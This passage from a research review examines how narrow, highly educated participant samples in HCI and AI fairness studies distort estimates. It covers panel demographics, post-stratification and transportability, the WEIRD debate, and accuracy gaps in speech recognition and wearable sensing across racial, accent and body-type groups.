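Of the 85 who remained, 80 had or were pursuing a college education, and 33 of them had or were pursuing an advanced or professional degree. The researchers wanted people with a basic knowledge of machine learning, and they say that the results may not apply to the wider public. They do not describe the people who dropped out, so readers cannot tell how much of the skew came from the mailing lists and how much from the checks.

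The raffle may have contributed to the losses. In the job-matching survey, which paid a fixed sum, only 14 of 1,100 people did not finish, although 189 failed the attention checks. The questionnaires also differed, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of payment.

Comprehension checks are more likely to remove people with less schooling. Saha and colleagues found that education predicted how well participants understood a fairness rule. In the four-country survey by Sasaki and colleagues, comprehension checks removed most of the French and American respondents.

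In *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments*, Luo, Ghanta and colleagues (2026) looked for people with no training or professional experience in AI. They asked 18 people to define what would make a credit-rating system fair, then helped them turn their ideas into measurable criteria. The researchers recruited them through a university's public postings and social media, and gave each a $20 voucher for attending in person for about 95 minutes.

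The 18 participants had nationalities from four continents and professions ranging from law to healthcare, but 11 held master's degrees and another three held bachelor's degrees. Although the study excluded AI specialists, the group was still unusually well educated. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that collecting a small sample in person probably narrowed the range of views.

### How educated are participants?

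Linxen and colleagues made the largest count of participants' education. Of the 2,768 CHI papers with human participants, 952 mentioned education and 667 (24% of the total) gave enough detail to classify it. Those 667 papers covered 149,068 people, of whom 70% were at university or had graduated. Fewer than 2% had left school by the end of lower secondary education. The average person worldwide has 8.4 years of schooling.

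The 70% figure counts individuals, so a few very large studies can dominate it, and it leaves out the three-quarters of papers without usable information. Income is even harder to assess. Only 126 papers (4.6%) mentioned it, and most of those described their participants only as "low income". Researchers apparently mention income mainly when they have recruited people poorer than usual.

Reporting is no better in research on fairness. Van Berkel and colleagues found that 64% of studies reported participants' gender and 50% their age, but only 24% reported education and 12% race. The reviewers counted even a phrase such as "a majority of participants" as reporting.

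Student samples are less common than critics of HCI sometimes suggest. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine (2016) examined every paper from the 2014 conference. After she removed studies with extreme or missing sample sizes, 71% of the rest reported whether participants were college students. Of the studies that reported this, 19% used only students. Van Berkel and colleagues mistakenly cite the 71% as the share of samples that included students.

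In Caine's breakdown by setting, about 30% of studies (91 of 306) included students. This share is approximate because the breakdown covers fewer studies than the 71% figure would imply. Students appeared in 36% of the in-person studies but only 13% of the remote ones. Caine suggests that researchers rely less on students when participants don't have to come to the laboratory. However, moving studies online does not necessarily make samples less educated, because recent graduates count as non-students.

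Online panels still supply too many graduates. *Fairness Perceptions in Regression-based Predictive Models* (2025) reports that its 83 Prolific participants were younger and more educated than the American population in the census. Saha and colleagues recruited through Cint, a service that supplies survey respondents, and aimed to match the census on education, ethnicity, gender and age. The first group was too educated, so they ran a second round mainly for people without bachelor's degrees. In the final sample of 349, 42.7% still had a degree, compared with 29.4% in the census.

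### What "representative" means on a panel

Researchers sometimes call a panel sample representative after matching it to the population on only a few characteristics. *Are we collaborative yet?* (2026), a British study of how delays affect people working together online, balanced 300 Prolific participants by sex and age and used the demographic data to argue that the sample represented the United Kingdom. Matching on sex and age does not ensure that a sample has the same share of graduates or unemployed people as the population.

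Prolific sells a "representative sample" option with quotas for age, sex, ethnicity and political affiliation. *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* tested it in late 2024 by giving the same survey to 1,510 Americans from Prolific and 1,099 recruited through Ipsos and other panels. The Ipsos sample also had quotas for education and income. It is a better comparison for education than the paper's census figures, which add up to only 78%.

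About 51% of the Prolific sample had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with 39% of the Ipsos sample. Only 0.7% of the Prolific sample, or about 11 people, had not finished high school, compared with 10.4% of the Ipsos sample. But only 6% of Prolific participants reported incomes above $100,000 a year, compared with 47% of Ipsos participants. This suggests that Prolific's members are well educated without being especially rich, though the income gap may partly reflect differences in how the panels record income.

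The table compares the share of graduates in several of these samples.

| Sample | Recruitment | Share with a degree |
|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues | University lists and LinkedIn | 94%, including current students |
| *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* | Mechanical Turk | At least 80% |
| Luo and colleagues | University postings and social media | 78% |
| *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* | Prolific, "representative" option | 51% |
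| Saha and colleagues | Cint, with census targets | 43% |
| *Prolific data may misestimate some AI attitudes* | Ipsos and other panels, with education quotas | 39% |
| US census, 2017 | Whole population | 29% |

People on web panels are also generally more tech-savvy than the broader population, according to 2019 work by Redmiles and colleagues that Saha and colleagues cite. The 2024 comparison found a similar difference between panels. In the Prolific sample, 64% had talked with a robot or AI and about 31% worked with AI, compared with 29% and 19% of the Ipsos sample. A bank that tests its loan system on Prolific may therefore hear from people who are unusually familiar with automated decisions.

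### What is known about employment

The reviews do not show how many HCI participants have jobs. Linxen and colleagues recorded country, education and income. Van Berkel and colleagues recorded gender, age, race and education, and Caine reported on student status, gender and age. Himmelsbach and colleagues, in a review that Linxen and colleagues describe, checked CHI papers for 16 characteristics, including class, parental status and religion but not employment. Student status is a poor substitute for employment status, since many students have jobs and many non-students do not.

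Researchers who use Prolific can often get better information at no extra cost. In *Are we collaborative yet?*, the platform supplied each participant's employment status, but the researchers had to ask about education themselves. The employment data are imperfect. *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't* (2026), a study of how much people work on Prolific, notes that participants report their own education and employment in the platform's screening questions. A person who loses a job may not update the answer, and it is unclear how someone who lives mainly on survey payments should answer.

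*The Daily Lives of Crowdsourced U.S. Respondents* provides some evidence on how much panel members work. It compares time diaries collected from 136 Mechanical Turk and 156 Prolific respondents with 468 responses to the American Time Use Survey from the same period. The American Time Use Survey is a probability survey, in which researchers draw people at random from the population with known chances of selection.

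Mechanical Turk respondents generally worked more than people in the national survey. Respondents from both platforms did less housework and care work, travelled less, and spent more time at home and alone. Hours of work are not the same as employment status, and the samples are small, but the diaries suggest that panels under-represent people who spend much of the day looking after others. Classifying participants only as employed or unemployed would miss this group.

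Company staff and most professional contacts are employed. It is unclear whether campus and panel samples skew towards or away from employed people. Full-time workers have less time for studies, while people between jobs have more time and more need of the money.

### Why work status matters for fairness

Many systems in fairness research make decisions about employment or use information about it to make other decisions. The credit data that Luo and colleagues used record how long each applicant has been in their current job, with "unemployed" as one possible value. Their participant table lists each person's professional field but not whether they were employed at the time.

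Who is recruited matters because people base their ideas of fairness partly on their own lives. Five of the 18 participants drew on their own disadvantages when thinking about how the system might be biased. One said he had been rejected because he was an immigrant. If nobody in the group has been unemployed, the researchers may never hear an objection to how the model treats unemployment.

The same problem can arise in studies of government benefits. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), 189 Prolific participants used explanations to work through tasks about maximising Social Security payments. Most were between 25 and 44 and had some college education or a bachelor's degree, yet the researchers called the sample representative of people in the United States. Most people who receive Social Security are retired or disabled. The study can still show whether its participants understood one explanation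 more easily than another, but it is weaker evidence about people who depend on the payments.

In gig work, the relevant difference between people is whether they rely on the system for income. A salaried participant can say whether a driver's rating seems fair, but is unlikely to know what happens to the driver's earnings when the rating falls.

Current employment is only a rough guide to relevant experience, since most people with jobs have applied for one and some have been turned down. Researchers could ask participants whether they have been through the kind of decision they are judging. Luo and colleagues asked about loans, and twelve participants had previously had one approved, five had no experience of loans and one preferred not to say. These categories do not show how many had been refused a loan, though refusal is probably the experience most relevant to whether a credit system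 seems fair.

Some HCI researchers recruit people whom the usual methods miss. Linxen and colleagues found only a small number of papers about people in Western countries with less education or income than the usual student samples, and they cite work by Dillahunt, Dombrowski, Redmiles, Saksono and their colleagues as examples. Many poor people work and some people without jobs are well off, so even these studies don't show how often HCI researchers recruit people who are looking for work.

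## How a skewed sample distorts an estimate

The error from a skewed sample depends on how much the sample's make-up differs from the target population's and how much the groups differ in what the researchers are measuring.

### The error in an average

Suppose a bank adds an explanation to each loan decision and wants to know how much this helps customers notice unfair decisions. For each group *k*, such as graduates or non-graduates, let τₖ be the effect of the explanation, pₖ the group's share of the target population and qₖ its share of the sample. (Here τ stands for an effect, not for the rank correlation in the conference audits.) Chance aside, the average effect in the sample is Σ qₖτₖ, where Σ means adding up over all the groups. The average in the population is Σ pₖτₖ. Subtracting the second from the first gives the error:

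error = Σ (qₖ − pₖ)τₖ

The error is zero if every group has the same share of the sample as of the population, because each qₖ − pₖ is then zero. It is also zero if the effect is the same in every group, because the differences qₖ − pₖ always add up to zero.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the error can be. In it, the explanation raises the detection of unfair decisions by 20 percentage points for graduates and not at all for anyone else. Graduates make up 30% of the bank's customers but 70% of the sample, which is also the share of CHI participants that Linxen and colleagues found to be students or graduates.

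- Average in the sample: 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 0 = 14 points
- Average in the population: 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6 points

The bank would report more than twice the true benefit and overlook that most of its customers gain nothing. Sample size does not appear in the formula, so recruiting 30,000 people in the same proportions would not reduce the error.

Schooling is a moderator in this example, a characteristic that changes the size of the effect. When the moderator is weak, the skew distorts the estimate only a little. If the explanation helped graduates by 12 points and everyone else by 10, the same sample would give an estimate of 11.4 points, and the true average would be 10.6.

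With more than two groups, the errors from over-recruiting can partly cancel. An online panel might have too many graduates, who gain more than average from the explanation, and too many young people, who gain less. The estimate is too high only if the over-recruited groups, on balance, gain more than average.

The formula applies to both error rates and the share of people who hold an opinion. Suppose 60% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates consider the bank's lending rule fair. The sample would show 54% approval when the true figure is 46%, and the bank would wrongly claim that a majority supports the rule.

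Groups can differ in such levels and still respond to a change in the same way. For instance, an explanation might raise the share of customers who notice an unfair decision from 50% to 60% among graduates and from 20% to 30% among non-graduates. Any mixture of the two groups gives the correct effect of 10 points, but a sample with too many graduates overestimates the share who notice. A narrow sample is therefore often safer for estimating the effect of a design feature than for estimating how many people approve of it.

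### Why gaps between groups need more participants

If the bank claims that its explanation works *equally well* for graduates and non-graduates, the evidence depends on how many people from each group took part, and no longer on the groups' shares of the population.

Studies of perceived fairness have a median of 34 participants. Suppose a study of that size includes 24 graduates and 10 non-graduates, and about 80% of each group manage to spot an unfair decision. The standard error, which measures how far a result typically strays by chance, is

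√(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 24 + 0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 10) ≈ 0.15

for the difference between the two success rates. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or about 30 percentage points. The researchers observed no gap at all, yet their data are compatible with a gap of nearly 30 points in favour of either group. For the average success rate of all 34 people, the interval is only about 13 points each way.

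Such a study would usually miss a real gap of 20 percentage points. If the true success rates were 80% and 60%, roughly one study in five would find a statistically significant difference. The other four might report no evidence of unequal performance, which a hurried reader could mistake for evidence of equality.

Recruiting thousands more graduates would barely narrow the interval. It would still extend about 25 points each way, because nearly all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the ten non-graduates. The researchers would need about 80 people in each group to detect a gap between 80% and 60% four times out of five.

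Even a representative sample can include too few members of a small group to compare that group with others. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a representative sample of 34 people contains one or two of its members. The sample is still fine for estimating the overall average, but researchers who want to compare groups may need to over-recruit the smaller one.

Testing whether the explanation's effect depends on schooling requires even more people, because only some members of each group can see the explanation. Splitting both groups in half leaves sets of 12, 12, 5 and 5 people. If about 80% of each set succeed, the interval for the difference between the two effects extends about 59 points each way, so a study of this size could not detect the 20-point difference that caused the error in the first example.

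### Post-stratification and its limits

When researchers know how large each group is in the population, they can correct the average after collecting the data. In post-stratification, they estimate the effect in each group and then average the estimates, weighted by population share. For the bank, that gives 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 0 = 6 points, the correct answer. This is the same as weighting each participant by pₖ ÷ qₖ, so each graduate counts as 0.43 of a person and each non-graduate as 2.33.

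The correction makes the estimate less precise. In the study of 34 people, the ten non-graduates would account for 70% of the result, and the interval for the average success rate would widen from about 13 percentage points each way to about 18.

Post-stratification fails for a group with no participants, because there is nobody to weight more heavily. Researchers can merge the missing group with a similar one, such as people who left school at 14 with people who left at 18, but they must then assume that the two groups respond alike. Post-stratification works almost as badly for very small groups. The "representative" Prolific sample had only about 11 people who had not finished high school. To give this group the same share as in the Ipsos sample, researchers would have to count each person in it about 15 times.

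Researchers sometimes weight survey results to match a population that includes people the survey could not have reached. *How does progressivity impact tax morale?* reports an online experiment with over 30,000 people in eight developing countries, where between 20% and 67% of the population had internet access. The researcher weighted the results to match the age and gender of the whole population, including people who were offline. The weighted and unweighted effects were almost identical. This is good evidence that the imbalance in age and gender did not matter much, but it cannot show whether people without internet access would have responded the same way.

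A large sample can still leave out some groups. *Designing and implementing an experimental survey on knowledge and perceptions* describes a survey about alcohol warning labels in 14 countries. In the first wave, most of the channels used to advertise the survey attracted mainly people with more education. The survey had many respondents and fairly high statistical power, but it still missed large parts of the general population.

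Post-stratification also assumes that the participants from each group resemble the rest of that group. Non-graduates who join an online panel, for example, may be unusually comfortable with computers and official forms. Suppose the bank's explanation helps these panel members by 10 points but gives no benefit to non-graduates on average. Post-stratification would then produce 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 10 = 13 points, still more than double the true average of 6. The weighted sample would match the population on education, and researchers could not detect the error from the data.

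### When a finding transfers to another population

Reweighting can also carry a result from one population to another, but only under certain assumptions about causes. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out what those assumptions are. In their first example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles, measure the effect of a treatment at each age, and want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, they can use

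P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z)

Here *z* is age, and P(y | do(x), z) is the probability of outcome *y* when researchers give treatment *x* to people of that age in Los Angeles. The asterisk marks New York, so P\*(z) is the share of New Yorkers of each age. The formula is the same calculation as post-stratification, with New York as the target population.

Pearl and Bareinboim then suppose that neither study recorded age, only language proficiency, which rises with age but does not influence the treatment or the outcome. Proficiency differs between the cities. New Yorkers may be the same age as people in Los Angeles but learn faster. In that case, the Los Angeles result applies in New York without reweighting, and adjusting for proficiency would introduce an error. Or New Yorkers may be older, in which case the unadjusted result may be wrong. The data look the same in both cases,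 so the researchers cannot choose the right calculation without knowing why proficiency differs.

A university degree may also stand in for something else. Suppose the bank's explanation contains a chart and gives a benefit of 25 points, but only to people who are used to reading charts. In the country where the bank ran its study, 80% of graduates and no non-graduates are used to charts, so the researchers observe an average benefit of 20 points for graduates and 0 for non-graduates. The bank then expands into a country where 30% of people are graduates, but only 40% of graduates and no non-graduates are used to charts. Reweighting by education predicts an average benefit of 0.3 × 20 = 6 points, but the true average is 0.3 × 0.4 × 25 = 3 points.

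Pearl and Bareinboim use selection diagrams to show such assumptions. Researchers draw the variables, with arrows from causes to effects, and add a square wherever the two populations might differ. A square pointing to age means that the age distributions may differ, which reweighting can correct. A square pointing to the outcome means that people of the same age may respond differently in the two cities, so reweighting by age is not enough. When researchers leave out a square, they assume that this part of the process works the same way in both cities. If every variable has a square, the trial in the first city offers no information about the second.

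The calculation changes again when the treatment affects the variable used for reweighting. For example, a drug may prevent heart disease partly by lowering cholesterol. Researchers then can't weight by the cholesterol levels that people in the new population had before anyone took the drug. Under further assumptions, they need the levels among people there who take it. Similarly, to predict how an explanation will work elsewhere, a bank would need to know how many people there understand it after seeing it. Their schooling alone may be a poor guide to that.

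In *A Causal Framework for Cross-Cultural Generalizability*, Deffner, Rohrer and McElreath (2022) apply this approach to behavioural research across societies. They use causal diagrams to work out which inferences carry over between populations, and they use simulated and real data to show how to project estimates from one population to another. Their diagrams can also represent a questionnaire that measures different things in different societies.

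That last problem is hard to solve with statistics alone. Researchers often test whether a questionnaire's items relate to each other, and to the total score, in the same way in each country. Bulbulia argues that these tests can't correct biases that come from how a study measured its variables or restricted its population. He redefines "weird" as "wrongly estimated inferences due to inappropriate restriction and distortion", which places the fault in researchers' conclusions rather than in their participants.

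### Experiments repeated on different samples

In practice, many experiments give similar results in very different samples. *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples* (Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix, 2018) examines 27 survey experiments first run on nationally representative samples of Americans and then repeated on Mechanical Turk with the same materials. Most of the national samples came from a panel that recruits people through random phone numbers or addresses and gives internet access to anyone who lacks it. Earlier work had shown that the average effects were similar in the two kinds of sample, and Coppock and colleagues wanted to know why.

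They considered two explanations, either of which would make the bias formula give zero. The effects might be much the same for everyone, or people might respond differently in ways unrelated to whether they end up on Mechanical Turk. To find out which was right, the team divided participants into 16 overlapping groups by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party, and compared the effects in each group.

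For every group, experiments with larger effects in the national sample also tended to have larger effects on Mechanical Turk. The slope of this relationship, where 1 means perfect agreement, ranged from 0.71 to 1.01. It was 0.93 for people without a college degree, 0.87 for college graduates and 0.72 for people who had been to graduate school. Of 393 comparisons of the same group in the two samples, 59 showed a significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, so some of the differences are probably real. No comparison showed a significant positive effect in one sample and a significant negative effect in the other.

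The team then compared groups of participants within each experiment. If graduates, for example, really responded more strongly than others to a particular message, they should have done so in both samples. But the groups that responded more strongly in one sample mostly did not do so in the other, and nearly all the group estimates were close to the experiment's overall average. Coppock and colleagues conclude that the samples agreed mainly because the effects hardly varied between people.

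That conclusion is plausible, but noisy estimates from small groups would also fail to match. The team acknowledges that its groups were fairly small and some tests may have had little statistical power. The analyses also used less data than the article suggests. It reports 101,745 survey responses, but according to *Errata* from 2026, this total counts some waves of respondents several times, and the analyses used 69,599 observations. For one pair of experiments, the article lists 5,243 people, but the analysis used 640. These corrections don't change any of the estimates.

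In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) compared countries more broadly by trying to replicate 28 psychology findings with 15,305 participants in 125 samples from 36 countries and territories. They ran each study in about half of the samples. Fifteen of the findings replicated. Results depended more on which effect the team studied than on where they studied it. Eleven findings varied significantly between samples, but only one exceeded the team's threshold for moderate variation.

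Part of this consistency arises because 13 of the 28 findings did not replicate, and an effect that is absent everywhere can't vary much from place to place. Most of the findings that did vary were among those with the largest overall effects.

The samples were also less diverse than the number of countries implies. *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity* points out that 39% of participants came from the United States and that every site was either a university or Mechanical Turk. The critique measures cultural distance using answers to the World Values Survey, an international survey of values and beliefs. Distances from the United States reach about 0.3 worldwide, but 91% of the samples came from countries that scored below 0.15. Many Labs 2 also divided countries into two categories, which put Chile with Germany and Sweden but separated it from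 Uruguay.

The critics tested whether the project could have found cultural differences by simulating similar projects in which effects shrank with a country's cultural distance from the United States. In one version, the effects were half as large in the most distant countries, and in another they were absent there. The critics conclude that the design had low power to detect such differences. Klein and colleagues had calculated their power to detect each effect overall, which takes far fewer participants than detecting a difference between cultures.

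The critics include all three researchers who coined the term WEIRD, so they have a stake in the outcome. But they report that their own reanalysis of the data, with a better measure of culture, did not substantially change the conclusions of Many Labs 2. A fair reading is that the project found little cultural variation among people who were mostly students or online workers, and that it could have missed a moderate amount.

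### Which effects this evidence covers

Coppock and colleagues compared people by education level but not by employment, and only within the United States. Klein and colleagues compared countries, but they recruited at universities and on Mechanical Turk, so they probably reached educated people almost everywhere. Neither project can therefore show how people with little schooling outside the United States would respond.

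Most of the American experiments tested whether text or other material changed people's social or political attitudes. They are therefore fairly good evidence that an experiment on Mechanical Turk can show whether rewording a bank's explanation makes it seem fairer to Americans in general. They are weaker evidence that such an experiment can show whether the explanation helps people find a mistake, because that depends on reading and arithmetic, which vary with schooling.

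Both projects also compared experimental effects, not baseline levels. An experiment can produce the same effect on Mechanical Turk as in a national sample even if far more people on Mechanical Turk approve of automated lending to begin with. Neither project tested a product's accuracy, so their results don't show how often a voice assistant misunderstands people with different accents.

### The dispute over convenience samples

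Some psychologists argue that critics of narrow samples ask for evidence that many studies do not need. Sherman (2024), in *There Is Nothing WEIRD About Basic Research*, separates basic research, which tests theories, from applied research, which tries to solve practical problems. He compares basic research to experiments on genetically identical mice, which biologists use because they vary so little that an effect is easier to see. Nobody claims that the results describe all mice. If a theory is correct, its prediction should hold for the participants at hand, whoever they are.

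One of Sherman's examples is the theory that people rely more on stereotypes when their minds are busy. A researcher might ask some students to count backwards by thirteens while they form an impression of someone. If those students give more stereotyped answers than the others, the result is consistent with the theory. It does not show that people in general stereotype more when they are distracted, although psychologists often write as if it did, and Sherman admits doing so himself. He recommends that researchers write more careful conclusions, but not necessarily that they recruit more widely.

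Sherman adds that a different sample is only one of many things researchers could vary. They might learn more by trying another way of distracting people or another measure of stereotyping. The bank's result may likewise depend on the layout of one screen, and testing a second layout on the same participants could be more useful than testing the first layout in another country.

Narrow samples can even help explain why groups differ. In an experiment that Sherman describes, researchers led University of Toronto students to act in ways that either helped or harmed the environment. Students with weak opinions about the environment changed them to fit what they had done, but students with firm opinions did not. The finding suggests that any group with weaker opinions, even an untested one, will be easier to influence in this way. In terms of the bias formula, the experiment identified a moderator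 that researchers can measure in other populations.

Talarico (2025) argues in *The merits of undergraduate student samples* that students can be the ideal participants for certain questions. A study of how students judge software that grades their essays would be one example.

Sherman's defence does not cover most claims about fair products. He says that when researchers develop or test an application, the sample must represent the people who will use it. An experiment with graduates could show that explanations *can* help people notice unfair decisions, and the 14-point result from the first example would be enough to show this. But "Our explanation helps customers" is a claim about an application, so by Sherman's standard it needs a sample of customers.

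In *Inconvenience and generalization in building a better psychology*, Kroupin, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2025) present their reply to Sherman's article as a supplement. They accept that convenience samples are useful but argue that psychologists also need diverse samples to describe more than a small part of how human thinking varies. Their suggestions include comparative and computational research, theories that predict where people will differ, and "inconvenient" samples from a wider range of cultures.

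The clearest disagreement is about what a paper should report. Sherman thinks authors of basic research should not have to describe their sample if it has no bearing on the theory, because any result might fail to generalise in endless ways. He especially criticises journals that expect researchers outside the West, but not Western researchers, to name their country in the title. Kroupin and colleagues want researchers to state how far every study's findings generalise, even if they never meant to generalise, so that readers can interpret the results correctly and apply them.

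Sherman is right that the burden should not fall only on non-Western researchers, but the case for reporting who the participants were is stronger in HCI. Designers use published experiments to decide what to build, and they may not know or care whether an experiment was meant to test a theory. A designer who reads that an explanation improved detection by 14 points needs to know that 70% of the participants were graduates, and ideally what the effect was in each group, before showing it to customers who are mostly not graduates.

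## Systems that work less well for people outside the study

A product's average accuracy can be misleading, as can the average benefit of an explanation. A voice assistant that gets 95% of commands right may still fail constantly for a group that gave few of those commands.

### Training data and test samples

If few of the speakers in a voice assistant's training recordings came from Glasgow, the assistant will probably make more mistakes with Glaswegians. The team won't notice the problem if none of the thirty people in its laboratory test is from Glasgow.

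The two problems need different remedies. Testing the assistant on Glaswegians shows how much less well it works for them, but doesn't improve it. Training it on more Glaswegian speech may help, but the team still has to test it on Glaswegians to find out whether it did.

User studies usually recruit people to test a system rather than to supply its training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained its speech recognition system, Whisper, on 680,000 hours of recordings. No laboratory study could supply that much speech. Narrow recruitment for user studies is therefore unlikely to have caused such a system's errors, but it can leave them undiscovered.

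### The 2020 test of five speech recognition systems

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested commercial systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They chose 2,141 short clips from each group, matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender, and compared each system's transcript with a human one. Their measure was the word error rate:

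WER = (S + D + I) ÷ N

S is the number of words the system got wrong, D the number it left out, I the number it added and N the number the person said. If someone says "set a timer for ten minutes" and the system writes "set a time for minutes", it has one wrong word and one missing word out of six, so the rate is 33%.

The five systems had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, with error rates of 27% and 15%. The error rate exceeded 50% in 23% of the clips from Black speakers but only 1.6% of those from white speakers.

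The results also varied by place. In the table, dialect density is the number of African American English features per word in a clip. The team measured it only for Black speakers.

| Place | Speakers | Median error rate | Average dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
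| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | – |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | – |

The expected gap was almost absent in Rochester, where speakers used the fewest dialect features. This suggests that the systems had trouble with a way of speaking that not all Black Americans share. But the study included only 13 people from Rochester, too few for the team to tell whether the result reflected the city or an unusual sample.

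All the Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and all the white speakers in California, so regional accents may explain part of the overall gap. Koenecke and colleagues doubt that accents explain most of it, because error rates rose with dialect density and were similar in the two Californian places.

To look for a cause, the team compared 206 pairs of short phrases with identical wording, such as "and my mother was a". The error rates were still about twice as high for Black speakers, so the systems struggled mainly with pronunciation and rhythm, not vocabulary or grammar. Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the developers had probably trained the systems on too little speech from Black people. This is plausible, but the team did not test it by varying the training data. The experiment did show that a wider test sample could reveal a large gap in systems already on the market.

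### Which speech gaps have narrowed

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognition models that anyone can download. All nine had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on LibriSpeech, a standard set of recordings with no information about the speakers' backgrounds. The team then tested the models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading the same sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate of any ethnic group on every model.

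On the largest version of Whisper, however, the error rates for Black and white speakers were close, at 10.25% and 9.42%. The published 95% intervals overlap, and imply that the true gap could be anywhere from about half a point in favour of Black speakers to about two points against them. The worst-served of the seven ethnic groups still had about three times the error rate of the best-served, down from about four times on the smallest version.

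A small gap does not necessarily mean a better product. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, a newer model, had a much wider gap than Whisper but made fewer mistakes with both groups. Its error rates were 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for white speakers. Ginjala and colleagues therefore recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the relative gap.

The 2020 recordings were conversations, and the newer ones are of people reading aloud, which is easier to transcribe. The results therefore do not show that the racial gap has fallen from 16 points in 2020 to one point in Whisper.

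Although the same version of Whisper had narrowed one gap, it widened the gap for Indian accents. In another set of recordings, the error rate for Indian-accented English was 17.6% on the small version, 13.2% on the medium one and 19.0% on the largest, which often inserted words that nobody had said.

Metzger and colleagues looked for a longer trend by testing 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. For each set, they compared standard American or southern British English with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 to 26 percentage points, and it shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. In one of those two, it widened again with the latest releases.

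The method makes the gaps look larger than usual because the team picked the worst-served accent from as many as 22. The systems also came from different developers, so a later one is not always an improved version of an earlier one. The largest setback, 65 points, came with a Meta model designed mainly to cover more languages. Still, the results are good evidence that accent gaps do not close automatically as newer systems appear.

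### How far training data explain the gaps

An experiment with Jamaican Patois gives more direct evidence about training data. *TRIDENT* (2025) reports that Madden and colleagues found an error rate of 89% on Patois for the large version of Whisper. After they trained the medium-sized version further on Patois recordings, its error rate was 30%. The smaller model would normally be less accurate, so the extra recordings very probably explain its lower error rate.

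*TRIDENT* also argues that more data helps more than a bigger model. The formula it quotes hardly supports this, since doubling the data cuts errors by about 17% and doubling the model's size cuts them by about 16%.

Balancing the training data may not make speech recognition equally accurate across dialects. Mojarad and Tang (2026), in *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, cite a study of Irish in which accuracy still differed between dialects after researchers balanced the data. They also tested five models on 10,036 utterances from 223 African American speakers, examining two features of the dialect: shortening a final pair of consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", and leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". Larger or better-trained versions of a model made fewer errors overall, but they did not consistently reduce the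 extra errors associated with either feature.

National and ethnic labels can also hide which speakers a system serves poorly. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025) reports average error rates as low as 12–18% for Kenyan and Ugandan English, but two or three times as high for West and North African accents. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2024 study in which Whisper was more accurate with North American accents than with British or Australian ones. A test with only American participants would miss that gap, even though all three groups count as WEIRD.

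In the 2020 test, the error rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women. *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English* (2025) found no significant difference between men and women, contrary to what researchers expected, although younger speakers had higher error rates than older ones. The two studies used different systems and recordings, so the gender gap may remain in the systems tested in 2020.

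### Wearable and phone sensing

Watches, rings and phones use sensors to estimate things like heart rate, sleep and activity. Research teams in this field often collect their own small datasets, so the same volunteers may supply both the training data and the test data. If the volunteers are all alike, the device may work badly for other people and the test will not show it.

Yfantidou, Constantinides and colleagues (2023), in *(Un)fair devices*, reviewed how often researchers check whether systems work less well for some groups of people, and have since extended the review to 2025. They searched a leading journal for papers on mobile and wearable devices that contained a word such as "fair" or "bias". Of the 957 results, 89 (9%) compared performance across characteristics such as age, sex, race or body weight. Those 89 are about 5% of everything the journal published. In five other journals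 and conferences in 2022, 12 of 245 search results made such a comparison.

The samples are narrow. Among papers where Yfantidou and colleagues could identify the participants' country, almost six in ten had American participants. Fewer than two in ten papers reported education, and in those the median sample had 116 people, 76 of them college-educated. Only one in ten papers reported race, and 89% of the participants in those papers were white. Employment status was also among the least reported characteristics.

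One study of a detector for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, could not assess the effect of skin tone because 88.7% of its participants were white. The study therefore does not show whether the detector works equally well on darker skin.

The review describes many gaps but gives few sizes, and the gaps have different causes:

- **Training data.** A speech recogniser that used a phone's motion sensor was affected by differences between male and female voices. Balancing the training data reduced the effect.
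- **Physical signals.** Wrist-worn blood pressure sensors get a poorer signal from overweight people because the artery lies deeper. More training data might help the software compensate, but it would not improve the signal.
- **Testing.** Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in blood by shining light through the skin, are less accurate for people of colour. Yfantidou and colleagues connect this to testing on mostly white populations, which explains why the problem went unnoticed better than it explains the error itself.

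Some expected gaps were small. A system that measured breathing with a thermal camera had only slightly higher errors for overweight people and was less affected by body weight than smartwatches were.

Many of these differences have little to do with whether participants come from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. A sample from twenty countries could still miss them if everyone in it were young and slim.

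### Translation apps and the choice of task

A test that gives everyone the same task can also miss a performance gap. In *Unmet Needs and Opportunities for Mobile Translation AI*, Evans, Donsbach and colleagues (2020) studied US-based travellers, migrant workers in India and immigrants in the United States. They point out that companies often present translation apps as travel aids, although people need translation for much more. They compared the groups' needs rather than the apps' error rates, so the study does not show how large any performance gap is.

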